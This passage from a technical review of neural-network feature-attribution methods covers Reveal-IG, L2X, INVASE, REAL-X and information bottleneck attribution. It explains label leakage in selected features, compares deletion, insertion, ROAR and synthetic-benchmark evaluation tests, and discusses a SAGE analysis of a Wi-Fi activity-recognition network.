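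For tabular data, Reveal-IG uses values from the training data and gradually gives more weight to those near the actual value. It uses entropy to measure how much of each feature it has revealed. Each feature starts with 99% of its original entropy and ends with 5%, and all features lose entropy at the same relative rate. The scores, however, are in units of the model's output.

The three-bit example shows why the rate matters. Suppose the model computes X1 XOR X2, and the input is X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that X1 and X2 take their actual values. The average output is

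G = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

It rises from 0.5 to 1 as both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 1. If they rise together, X1 and X2 each get 0.25, and X3 gets 0 because the model ignores it. If the method fully revealed X1 before starting on X2, X1 would get 0 and X2 would get 0.5. SHAP with marginal sampling also gives X1 and X2 0.25 each, but it reveals each feature all at once and averages over both orders.

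Reveal-IG can also avoid some of the errors that come from following a single path of inputs. Murphy and Shrestha tested a function of two variables that was flat except for one bump. They moved the bump in a circle while explaining a fixed point some distance away. Integrated Gradients' scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the starting point to the fixed point. Reveal-IG's scores changed less because its broad early distributions average the bump with its surroundings.

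Reveal-IG draws features independently, so like marginal sampling it can test the model on combinations that never occur. For images, the final distributions still have some spread, so the scores explain the average output near the image rather than the exact output for it. The method is also slower than others, especially on tables. Explaining an image classified by ResNet-50 takes about 1.1 seconds, roughly seven times as long as with Integrated Gradients. Explaining one row of the bike-rental data takes about 1.5 seconds, while SHAP and LIME need only a few milliseconds.

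## Masks, chosen subsets and removal compared

An IBA mask can let any fraction of an activation through. Several other methods keep a few features of each input and hide the rest completely. Like SAGE, these methods belong to the removal family, so they help show what a bottleneck has in common with SAGE. Research on them also uncovered label leakage, where the choice of features reveals the label. IBA has a version of this problem too.

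### Networks that choose features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which looks for the k features of each input that carry the most information about a model's output. It maximises

I(X_S;Y), with k features in S,

where Y is a random label that follows the model's predicted probabilities, and S can differ from input to input. They prove that the best choice for an input x minimises the average of log₂ (1/p(Y|x_S)). This is the number of bits it takes to describe the model's output to someone who sees only the chosen features.

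Solving this directly is impractical because the probabilities p(Y|x_S) are unknown and there are too many subsets to try. L2X therefore trains two networks together:

1. The selector reads the whole input and gives every feature a weight.
2. It makes k random draws, in which features with higher weights are more likely to come up. The same feature can come up twice, so L2X may keep fewer than k. A smooth approximation replaces each draw so that gradients can pass through it.
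3. L2X sets all the other features to zero.
4. The predictor tries to reproduce the explained model's output from what is left.
5. Both networks adjust to lower the predictor's cross-entropy loss.

Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information, as in the trainable bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues. After training, L2X keeps the k features with the highest weights. It explains an input with one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP must evaluate the model thousands of times. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) later showed that the same objective is a lower bound on the likelihood of a statistical model that predicts from selected features.

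L2X uses the same k for every input, although some inputs may need more features than others. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their selector gives each feature its own probability of staying visible, and training maximises the average of

log f(y|x_S) − λ|S|,

where f(y|x_S) is the predictor's probability for the true label and |S| is the number of visible features. (Here λ is a price per feature. Earlier sections used the same letter for IBA's mask values.) INVASE learns by trial and error. The selector draws a subset, the predictor makes a prediction from it, and the subset becomes more likely if the result was better than expected. A third network, the baseline, sees the whole input and supplies the expectation. Subtracting its score makes the updates less noisy without changing which subset is best.

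Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, combined this kind of selection with the information bottleneck. Their method, VIBI, aims to maximise

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T),

where T is the input with only the chosen parts visible and Y is the model's decision. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes its two parts, an explainer that picks chunks of the input and an approximator that imitates the model. L2X has only the first term of the objective, as *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) points out. That paper also replaced the model's outputs with the true labels in VIBI's training and found that the selected features were as good or better. This is useful for finding informative features, but the result no longer explains a particular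 model.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed REAL-X, which uses the same penalty as INVASE. To prevent label leakage, REAL-X trains its predictor on random subsets of features instead of the subsets its selector chooses.

### A price per feature or a price per bit

In the removal framework, Covert and colleagues write the goal of INVASE and REAL-X as finding the set S that maximises

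u(S) − λ|S|,

where u(S) is minus the loss when only the features in S are available. IBA minimises the loss plus β times the information that passes, which is the same as maximising

−loss − β × (bits that pass).

If the mask could only be open or closed, and every open feature added b bits, the second expression would become u(S) − βb|S|. A count penalty is therefore the special case in which all features add the same number of bits. When the penalty is measured in bits, a feature that records flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten adds less than half as much as one that records flips of a fair coin. An exact copy of a visible feature should add nothing, although IBA's separate bounds still count it.

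| Method | Mask | What it tries to predict | Limit or price | What makes the partial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Hard, on features | The model's output | Exactly k features | A predictor trained with the selector |
| INVASE | Hard, on features | The true label | λ per feature | A predictor trained with the selector |
| VIBI | Hard, on chunks of the input | The model's decision | β per bit | An approximator of the model |
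| REAL-X | Hard, on features | The true label or the model's output | λ per feature | A predictor trained on random subsets |
| IBA | Soft, on activations | A chosen label | β per bit | The original network, unchanged |

IBA isn't one of the 26 methods in the framework. Covert and colleagues mention it only as an example of a method that learns an explainer after the model is trained. That description suits the readout version better than the per-sample version, which fits a new mask to every image.

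We can still describe IBA by the framework's three choices. IBA removes an activation by replacing it with independent noise, which resembles the removal rule that draws every missing feature independently. The behaviour it explains is the loss on one labelled example, which LossSHAP also divides among the features. Its summary, like those of INVASE and REAL-X, combines a low loss with a low penalty, but IBA reports how many bits pass at each location instead of a set of features.

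IBA fits the framework only loosely, mainly because it removes activations instead of inputs. The pixels under a closed location can still affect the prediction through nearby activations, but the framework requires that removed features have no influence on the output. If we treated the activations as the features and the later layers as the model, a fully closed activation would meet this requirement. InputIBA comes closer to ordinary feature removal because its final mask applies to pixels.

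Partly open masks don't meet the requirement either, because an activation at half strength still depends on its original value. Covert and colleagues exclude blurring from full removal for the same reason. Sarpong and Commey define a mask more broadly, as a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that blend the input with a reference. IBA's formula is a blend of this kind, with noise as the reference. Several methods in the framework, including L2X, also use masks between 0 and 1 during the search, but only to approximate a choice between keeping and removing each feature. In IBA, the intermediate values are part of the result because they determine the number of bits.

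Covert and colleagues warn that methods that select a set of features are likely to pick only one from a correlated group. IBA's mask can do the same, for example by hiding one of two dogs in a photograph.

### Bits about the label and bits about the input

SAGE and IBA can both give scores in bits, but the scores measure different quantities. In the three-bit example, suppose the model computes X1 XOR X2, and a bottleneck on the inputs can either keep each feature or replace it with a random bit. Averaging the model's predictions over the random bits before computing the loss makes the comparison with SAGE as close as possible.

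Hiding either X1 or X2 makes the averaged prediction 50%, so the bottleneck keeps both or neither. It keeps both when the penalty, 2β, is less than the 1 bit they reduce the loss by, which again means β is below 1/2. It then assigns 1 bit to X1, 1 bit to X2 and 0 to X3.

The label has only one bit, but these scores add up to two because the bottleneck measures how much of the input's information must pass through for the model to predict the label. SAGE divides the one bit about the label between the features, giving X1 and X2 half a bit each with marginal sampling. An IBA total therefore does not measure the features' predictive power, and a region's score is not its share of the label's information.

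The difference grows when the input contains detail that the model doesn't use. Suppose X1 is a random whole number from 0 to 255, and the model uses only whether it is odd or even. The marginal SAGE values stay the same. But keeping X1 now takes eight bits instead of one, so the bottleneck assigns 8 bits to X1 and 1 to X2, even though the prediction needs only one bit from each. It keeps them only when β is below 1/9.

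A more flexible bottleneck would not have this problem. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) places a separate bottleneck after each input feature and trains it to produce a compressed representation. Such a bottleneck could pass only whether X1 is odd or even, which takes one bit. The total would still be two bits, because each bottleneck receives only one feature and so cannot compute the XOR. Varying β produces a series of models that use progressively less information about the features and make progressively larger errors. This shows which features a model should use a limited number of bits on, which neither SAGE nor IBA shows directly.

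Like a permutation test, IBA averages the losses, whereas SAGE averages the predictions before computing the loss. In the example, replacing X1 with a random bit makes the model assign probability 1 to the wrong label half the time, so the average loss is infinite and the mask would keep both features at any β. The next table uses a model that assigns 99% probability to X1 XOR X2, which makes the losses finite.

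| Features kept | Input bits that pass | Loss of the average prediction | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of them | 1 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 3.33 |

The bottleneck keeps both features up to a β of 1.66 if we average the losses, as IBA does, but only below 0.49 if we average the predictions before computing the loss. The range is wider for IBA because its loss also penalizes confident wrong predictions on noisy inputs. An overconfident network may therefore need a more open mask than a less confident one, even if both use the same features.

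### How the choice of features can give away the label

A selector has access to the whole input, so it can compute the label and encode it in its choice of which features to show. Suppose a selector for the three-bit example shows X1 when the label is 1 and nothing when the label is 0. A predictor trained alongside it can learn that a visible feature means 1. Its predictions are perfect, and the selector shows only half a feature on average. A selector that doesn't encode the label in its choice has to show two features every time, so it scores worse on INVASE's objective.

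The problem lies in what the mutual information counts. If the predictor can tell which features are visible, the information it receives is

I(S,X_S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S).

The first term is what the choice of features reveals about the label, and the second is what their values add. In the example, the first term is one bit and the second is zero. Someone looking at the explanations would see that X1 is sometimes important and learn nothing about X2.

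Jethani and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness of training the selector and predictor together. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under a penalty on the number of features selected picks at most one feature per input. The argument extends to uncertain labels, because each possible mask can encode a different set of predicted probabilities.

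In one experiment on handwritten digits, L2X could select only one pixel per image, yet its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The value of a single pixel doesn't contain enough information for this, so the position of the selected pixel must have identified the digit.

To detect such codes, they built EVAL-X, a separate predictor that trains on images with each pixel hidden at random half the time. Because the hiding doesn't depend on the image, EVAL-X has no code to learn, and its predictions approach the correct probabilities given only the visible values. They also tested BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X, to check that any improvement didn't come from a better optimiser.

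| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The size of these gaps may partly reflect how the methods were tuned and evaluated. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping the method's own accuracy within 5% of a full model's. This rule favours codes, which keep that accuracy high with very few pixels. L2X might have leaked less with a larger k. Also, nearly every image used to train EVAL-X had about half of its 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X had almost no training on images with one visible pixel. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these details, since one pixel could not support an accuracy of 96% without a code.

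Leakage can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. When troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is useful for predicting death. When it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pass the predictor the cardiac image for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others. The predictor can then infer the troponin level from the type of image, so the explanation never needs to include it.

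In tests on three simulated datasets, an eleventh feature determined which of the other ten affected the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, compared with 24% to 62% of the time for L2X and 38% to 47% for INVASE. But 3% to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, which gives it an advantage in the digit comparison. In a test that avoids this problem, two radiologists looked at explanations for 50 chest X-rays and ranked the methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is good evidence that separate training produces more useful explanations, at least for a condition that doctors diagnose from the visible outline of the heart.

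### Leakage that random training does not remove

Training the predictor on random subsets stops it from learning a code, but the selector can still choose features whose values point to the answer. Suppose three independent witnesses each report a coin toss correctly nine times in ten. A selector hears all three and shows the predictor one report from the majority. Which witness it picks carries no information about the toss, so the first term of the formula above is zero. The report shown is still correct 97.2% of the time, because the majority is right that often.

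The table gives the loss for someone who sees only one report.

| Whose report, and how it is read | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same witness every time | 0.47 bits |
| A witness from the majority, read by a perfect EVAL-X | 0.24 bits |
| A witness from the majority, read by someone who knows how the selector chooses | 0.18 bits |

EVAL-X treats every report as 90% reliable, so it doesn't use the selector's rule. It still scores this selection far higher than an honest choice of one witness. REAL-X optimises the same kind of score, and with a penalty of 0.3 bits per feature, its objective would also favour showing one witness from the majority. If the witnesses disagree, the explanation leaves out the dissenting report, so the evidence looks unanimous.

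Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a definition that covers such cases in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call an explanation "encoding" when it allows better predictions than the values it shows could support, and they identify the extra predictive power through conditional dependence. In the witness example, the selector's choice of witness gives information about the coin even after we know what that witness said. It raises the probability that the report is correct from 90% to 97.2%, whereas a non-encoding selection would leave it at 90%.

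The definition suggests measuring leakage by training one predictor on random subsets and another on the subsets that the selector chooses. If both are optimal, the difference between their losses on the chosen subsets is the average KL divergence between the label's probabilities with and without knowledge of the selector's choice. The difference is zero only if the choice adds no information about the label. It is 0.06 bits for the witnesses, and the large gap in accuracy for L2X's single pixels is also a sign of leakage. A good score from either predictor alone would not rule out leakage.

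Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues also found it in explanations that a large language model generated. A person who writes an explanation after deciding on an answer could do the same by quoting only the evidence that agrees with that answer.

### When the mask is fitted to the label

IBA is less exposed to arbitrary codes than L2X because it leaves the original network unchanged. The network never trains on the masks, so it can't learn that a certain mask shape stands for a certain label. A mask could still happen to exploit a quirk of the network. Meaningful Perturbations, an older method that fits masks to images, guards against this by smoothing the mask and slightly shifting the image during fitting. IBA's smoothing probably helps in the same way.

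The per-sample version of IBA fits its mask to a label the user supplies, so the mask can hide evidence against that label. Schulz and colleagues say this is why ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4% at β = 10/k. They also observe that the network usually gives the target label a probability close to 1 after the mask is fitted.

The increase must come largely from the label, because the readout version, which doesn't use the label, lowered accuracy to 66.0% at the same β. The witness example shows how the label can help. A network that receives all three reports is right 97.2% of the time. A mask fitted to the true result can hide whichever witnesses are wrong, and the averaged prediction is then right unless all three are wrong, which happens once in a thousand tosses.

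When the network classifies an image correctly, hiding counter-evidence may do little harm. The map can make a difficult case look easy, but it still shows a set of activations that is enough for the prediction. However, the network originally misclassified 24% of the images, and the masks must have corrected at least 93% of these to produce the reported increase. For the corrected images, a map fitted to the true label explains a prediction that the network made only with the mask.

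Someone who wants to explain a mistake should therefore fit the mask to the class that the network predicted. A second map, fitted to the strongest competing class, can show evidence that the first one hides. Comparing the network's confidence with and without the mask is also useful, because a large increase with the mask means that the map leaves out evidence that originally made the network less certain.

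## Testing whether the highlighted regions matter

Researchers have to test attribution maps indirectly because they can't look up which pixels a trained image classifier used. Most tests remove parts of an image and record how the prediction changes. Others compare the map with boxes that people drew around objects, or check that the map changes when the network does.

### Removing pixels in order of importance

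Deletion and insertion are two of the most widely used tests. Deletion ranks an image's N pixels from the highest score to the lowest and replaces them with a blank value in that order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the deletion score as the average probability of the explained class along the way:

deletion = (1/N) Σ f(image without its k highest pixels),

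where k runs from 1 to N. A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion adds the pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, so a high score is good. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they can't show whether an IBA score of 3 bits is correct.

The two tests can prefer different maps. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, each covering 10% of the image, and the network predicts "dog" whenever at least half of either one is visible. One map highlights both dogs equally and another highlights only the left one. If pixels with equal scores come in random order, the results are:

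| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dogs | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Left dog only | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Deletion tests whether the prediction needs the highlighted pixels, while insertion tests whether those pixels are enough to produce it. IBA's mask only has to keep enough evidence, so IBA could well produce the second map. Real networks can behave differently. In image segmentation, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tends to favour broad maps, and therefore doesn't rank methods by insertion alone.

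In their degradation test, Schulz and colleagues divided each image into tiles and replaced the tiles one at a time with a constant value. They did this twice, starting once with the most relevant tile and once with the least relevant. The second order matters because changing a small part of an image can disrupt a network even if that part holds no useful evidence. They rescaled the class probability p to (p − b)/(t − b), where t is the network's average top probability on intact images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones. Plotting the rescaled probability as tiles are replaced gives one curve for each order. The score is the area between the two curves, and a random ranking scores zero.

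Sensitivity-n also uses the size of the scores. It sets n randomly chosen pixels to zero, adds up their scores and records how far the network's output for the class falls. It repeats this with many random sets and computes the correlation between the summed scores and the drops. When Schulz and colleagues removed single pixels, every method's correlation was in the lowest tenth of the scale, which made the methods hard to tell apart. Removing 8 × 8 tiles raised the correlations to about 30% of the scale, and IBA did best on both networks once more than 2% of the image was missing.

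### IBA's results in 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines. The strongest baseline was usually GuidedGrad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer, and Guided Backpropagation sends a modified gradient back to the pixels. The box scores in the table are the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a box around the object. A random map gets 0.167.

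| Test | IBA, β = 10/k | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, degradation, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| ResNet-50, degradation, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 |
| ResNet-50, boxes | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| VGG-16, boxes | 0.593 | 0.441 |

IBA won five of the six comparisons, but its margins on the degradation test are small. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's β, learning rate and amount of smoothing to do well on that test, while the baselines kept the settings their own authors had suggested. Changing β alone to 100/k would have made IBA lose all four degradation comparisons. IBA's lead on boxes is much larger and holds at all three values of β they tried.

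### Retraining on degraded images

A deletion test runs the network on images with missing pixels, unlike the images it was trained on. The prediction may change because of this difference, even if the missing pixels held little information. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) avoids this problem by removing the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and training a new network on the result. If those pixels were important, the new network should be less accurate than the original.

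Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA by running ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. IBA and InputIBA did much better, but Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth region that preserves the prediction, did slightly better still. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap, so a ROAR score depends partly on how smooth the map is.

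A larger problem is that the retrained network is a different model. In the three-bit example, removing X1 would not lower the new network's accuracy even if the original network relied on X1, because the new network can use the copy, X3, instead. ROAR is therefore closer to a test of what information the data contain than of what a given model uses.

Retraining also allows label leakage. If the removed pixels leave a blank patch in the shape of a dog, a new network can learn from that shape that the image contained a dog. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results of such tests. Their alternative, remove-and-debias (ROAD), reduces this leakage and needs no retraining, which cuts the computation by up to 99%.

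### Boxes and randomised weights

Box tests need no altered images, but they measure how well a map agrees with boxes drawn by people. A network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, and a map that correctly highlighted the tracks would then get a low score. Boxes also include background around objects that are not rectangular. Schulz and colleagues used only the 11,849 validation images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture, since a large box is easy to hit by chance.

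Zhang and colleagues objected that counting top pixels ignores how the rest of the attribution spreads outside the box. To compute their effective heat ratio, they raise a threshold step by step, divide the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold, and summarise the ratios over all thresholds. On 1,000 images with VGG-16, InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356, Grad-CAM 0.283 and DeepSHAP 0.183. Much of the gap between IBA and InputIBA is probably due to IBA's coarser maps.

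Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421 on the same test, well above IBA, but did badly on ROAR. Its maps also barely change when researchers replace a large part of the network's weights with random numbers. It seems to trace the visible edges of objects whether or not the network uses them, and edges often lie inside boxes. *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of InputIBA's developers, describes such conflicts between tests as a further complication for the field.

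The randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and compares each new map with the original. Randomising only the last layer lowered the similarity of IBA's maps to the originals by about 0.4, on an index where identical maps score 1. InputIBA's maps also changed quickly. A method that fails this test cannot be explaining what the network learned, but passing is only weak evidence in a method's favour, because random maps that changed with the weights would also pass.

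### Vision transformers

These results are several years old and come from convolutional networks. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested CoIBA, their multi-layer bottleneck, against IBA and five other methods on vision transformers, using 6,000 ImageNet images. The table gives results for two of the models. Each ROAD score is the average result after removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels.

| Model and test | IBA | Best of the other five | CoIBA |
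|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, deletion (lower is better) | 17.2 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B, insertion (higher is better) | 59.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| ViT-B, ROAD, most relevant first (lower is better) | 21.0 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| ViT-B, ROAD, least relevant first (higher is better) | 68.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| DeiT-B, deletion | 14.0 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| DeiT-B, insertion | 50.2 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| DeiT-B, ROAD, most relevant first | 15.6 | 14.7 | 11.6 |
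| DeiT-B, ROAD, least relevant first | 61.5 | 61.2 | 67.1 |

CoIBA led on all ten models in the main deletion and insertion comparison and on all five in the ROAD comparison. The original IBA is no longer clearly ahead of the other methods. Excluding CoIBA, it ranked first or second on every model when ROAD removed the least relevant pixels first, but it never ranked first when ROAD removed the most relevant pixels first. We would expect this from a mask chosen to keep sufficient evidence, since it may leave out some of the necessary evidence.

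Some of CoIBA's lead may come from tuning. Hong and colleagues chose its layers partly by their deletion and insertion scores but kept IBA at layer 6, even though IBA's best layer varies from image to image. CoIBA did less well on other tests. In the paper's supplement, its effective heat ratio was higher than IBA's on DeiT-B (0.269 against 0.235) but lower on ViT-B (0.248 against 0.297). Hong and colleagues also report that CoIBA led on Sensitivity-n after 1,000 pixels were missing, but the correlations in their plots are so close to zero that the lead is weak evidence that CoIBA is better.

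A more controlled design would fix as many choices as possible in advance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies 13 attribution methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 images and processing every heatmap the same way. It explains the class that each network predicted, which matters for methods like IBA that can fit a mask to any label.

### Why removal tests can mislead

Deletion tests remove features, so they have the same problems as the removal rules they use. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with ResNet-50. They found that how the methods rank on the deletion test depends heavily on the value used to replace the removed features.

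They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting each pixel to zero lowers the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the output changes by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel matters more. Methods that multiply a weight by the pixel's value, such as Integrated Gradients, are therefore best when the test uses zeros, while methods that use the gradient alone are best when it uses noise.

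Insertion gave more stable rankings across 11 fill-in rules, but this stability is misleading because the test favors whichever map most quickly makes the image resemble the training data. The test starts with an almost entirely blank or distorted image, and 80% of the score comes from images very unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual fill-ins removed information while keeping the image similar to the training data. Many even led the network to predict a class confidently when they filled the whole image. They propose generating a fill-in image for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive, which improves the trade-off without eliminating it.

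Removing pixels can produce unnatural images that hide the difference between good attribution maps and useless ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise in a pixel-removal test and found that isolated missing pixels lower the prediction partly because they make the image unnatural. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing removal tests often do not reliably distinguish valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps.

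Tests that remove regions also favour methods that find important regions by removing them. In the 2020 Sensitivity-n test, Occlusion with 8 × 8 patches scored perfectly when few tiles were missing, because its scores are exactly the drops that the test measures. Schinagl and colleagues go further and train a network to produce maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. They also rank regions instead of single pixels, partly to stop the training from exploiting artefacts. Because the network is trained to optimise these two scores, good results on them are not independent evidence that its maps are right.

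The problem is milder for IBA. Removing the least relevant tiles first measures nearly the same thing IBA optimises, but it replaces pixels with a constant value instead of adding noise to activations. A good score shows that the regions IBA keeps are also enough for the prediction under another removal rule, but it doesn't settle whether the unaltered network relied on them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests reporting two reference scores with any removal test, one for a random order and one for the best order a brute-force search can find.

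Deletion scores are also harder to interpret when they come from two different networks. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* compares maps before and after a new kind of training. On a dataset of pet photographs, deletion scores were consistently worse after the training. Because the training changes both the network and its maps, we can't tell from the scores alone which change made them worse.

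### Networks whose used features are known

The most convincing tests start from a network whose behaviour researchers already understand. Using synthetic images does not guarantee that understanding. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on images designed so that objects in the centre and at the edge both mattered. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a map that correctly ignored the centre would have looked wrong when judged by the design of the images.

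One test uses a network whose weights were set by hand. The network finds the most common colour among several patches by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. Every pixel in a patch matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. Each method's score combines the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that its map highlights, and it needs at least 0.5 to pass. IBA passed for pixels that support the answer, and was the most faithful of the three smooth methods, ahead of Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations. It cannot show pixels that count against the answer. Integrated Gradients passed when its starting image matched the dark grey background but failed when that image was pure black.

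*AttributionLab* also used the network to check the removal tests. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking. The last column gives results for a version of the network with extra connections that make its output unpredictable when a pixel has an unfamiliar colour.

| Test | Normal network | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
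| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the extra connections, insertion was no better than chance at ranking the methods. Real networks may react less erratically than one with random connections, and counting colours is much simpler than recognising objects. But insertion did poorly even on the normal network, so a better insertion score alone is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

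In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods on an ordinary ImageNet network using inputs they had designed. They placed small patches on an image of random noise and optimised each patch to have a chosen effect on the output. One patch might raise the score for class A, while another raises the score for class B and leaves A unchanged. A map for class A should give the second patch no attribution. IBA scored 0.211 on a measure of how much attribution this irrelevant patch received (lower is better), compared with 0.534 for Integrated Gradients and 1.03 for DeepSHAP. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did better than IBA, at 0.135 and 0.047. IBA's score rose to 0.315 at the earliest layer tested.

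In another experiment, Khakzar and colleagues used two patches that were each enough for the same prediction and measured the correlation between the attributions they received. IBA's correlation was −0.223, so when one patch got more, the other tended to get less. This confirms in a real network that IBA can give one of two redundant features more credit and the other less. Extremal Perturbations showed the same pattern more strongly, with a correlation of −0.680. Guided Backpropagation had the highest correlation, 0.703, but it also highlighted irrelevant patches, so its equal credit isn't evidence that it detected the redundancy.

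IBA also often wrongly highlighted an image's only patch when explaining a class that the patch did not affect. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly uses interventions to define which features matter and extends the idea to tables and time series.

The FunnyBirds benchmark, which Hong and colleagues used in 2025, tests for the same weakness with synthetic birds made of separate parts. Its four completeness tests include checking whether the parts that a map ranks highly preserve the prediction. The single-deletion test correlates each part's importance with the effect of removing it. The target sensitivity test uses images that mix parts from different classes and checks whether the map for each class highlights that class's parts. Generic and IIA are gradient-based methods for transformers.

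| Method | Four completeness tests | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 91.8 to 97.8 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 80.8 |
| CoIBA | 91.3 to 94.2 | 79.0 | 98.2 | 89.8 |
| Generic | 89.6 to 91.0 | 74.2 | 98.5 | 87.6 |
| IIA | 87.6 to 90.7 | 76.4 | 98.6 | 84.1 |

IBA had the best result on all four completeness tests but was far behind most methods on target sensitivity, so its maps may not reliably show why a network chose one class over another. CoIBA largely fixes this problem and has the highest overall score. Its lead is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because IIA's overall score appears to be a misprint. IIA's individual results give about 88, which would put CoIBA less than two points ahead.

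## Where these methods are used to explain deep models

A benchmark can test these methods on a network whose behaviour is known in advance. In applied work, researchers don't know which features their network uses, so they need to check the explanation another way, such as against a physical theory, a doctor's annotations or a further experiment.

### SAGE on neural networks

A person moving through a room disturbs Wi-Fi signals, and a neural network can learn to recognise the activity from the disturbance. In *XAI2CSI*, Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish an empty room, sitting, walking, running and jumping. Accuracy was between 88% and 98% when the training data covered every person, room and receiver position in the test. It fell to at most 65% for a person missing from the training data, and to at most 28% in an office missing from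 the training data, where guessing would give about 20%.

Guarino and colleagues wanted to know why the network fails on new people. They chose SAGE because, unlike LIME and SHAP, it scores features over a whole dataset. Their formula uses the conditional distribution of the missing features, but in practice they use marginal sampling, filling in missing values from a fixed background of 40 training examples per activity.

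They computed separate scores for examples that the network got right and examples that it got wrong. On the errors, nearly every frequency band had a negative score, and they conclude that the network misinterprets the frequencies. But a negative total was likely from the start, because the network probably does worse on these examples than its average prediction would. The scores do show that the harm was spread over the whole spectrum, so filtering out a few bands would probably not fix it.

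They blame the failures on signal strength, which depends heavily on the person and the room, and suggest that the network underuses phase differences between antennas that might generalise better. Networks trained on each kind of signal alone provide the closest thing to an independent check, and their results partly contradict this account. Phase did slightly better in new rooms and at new receiver positions, but signal strength did better on new people, the case the SAGE analysis covers. Signal strength at the fourth antenna mattered least to the network trained on everyone, yet it caused many of the errors on one new person. This more specific finding would be easier to test, by retraining without that antenna.

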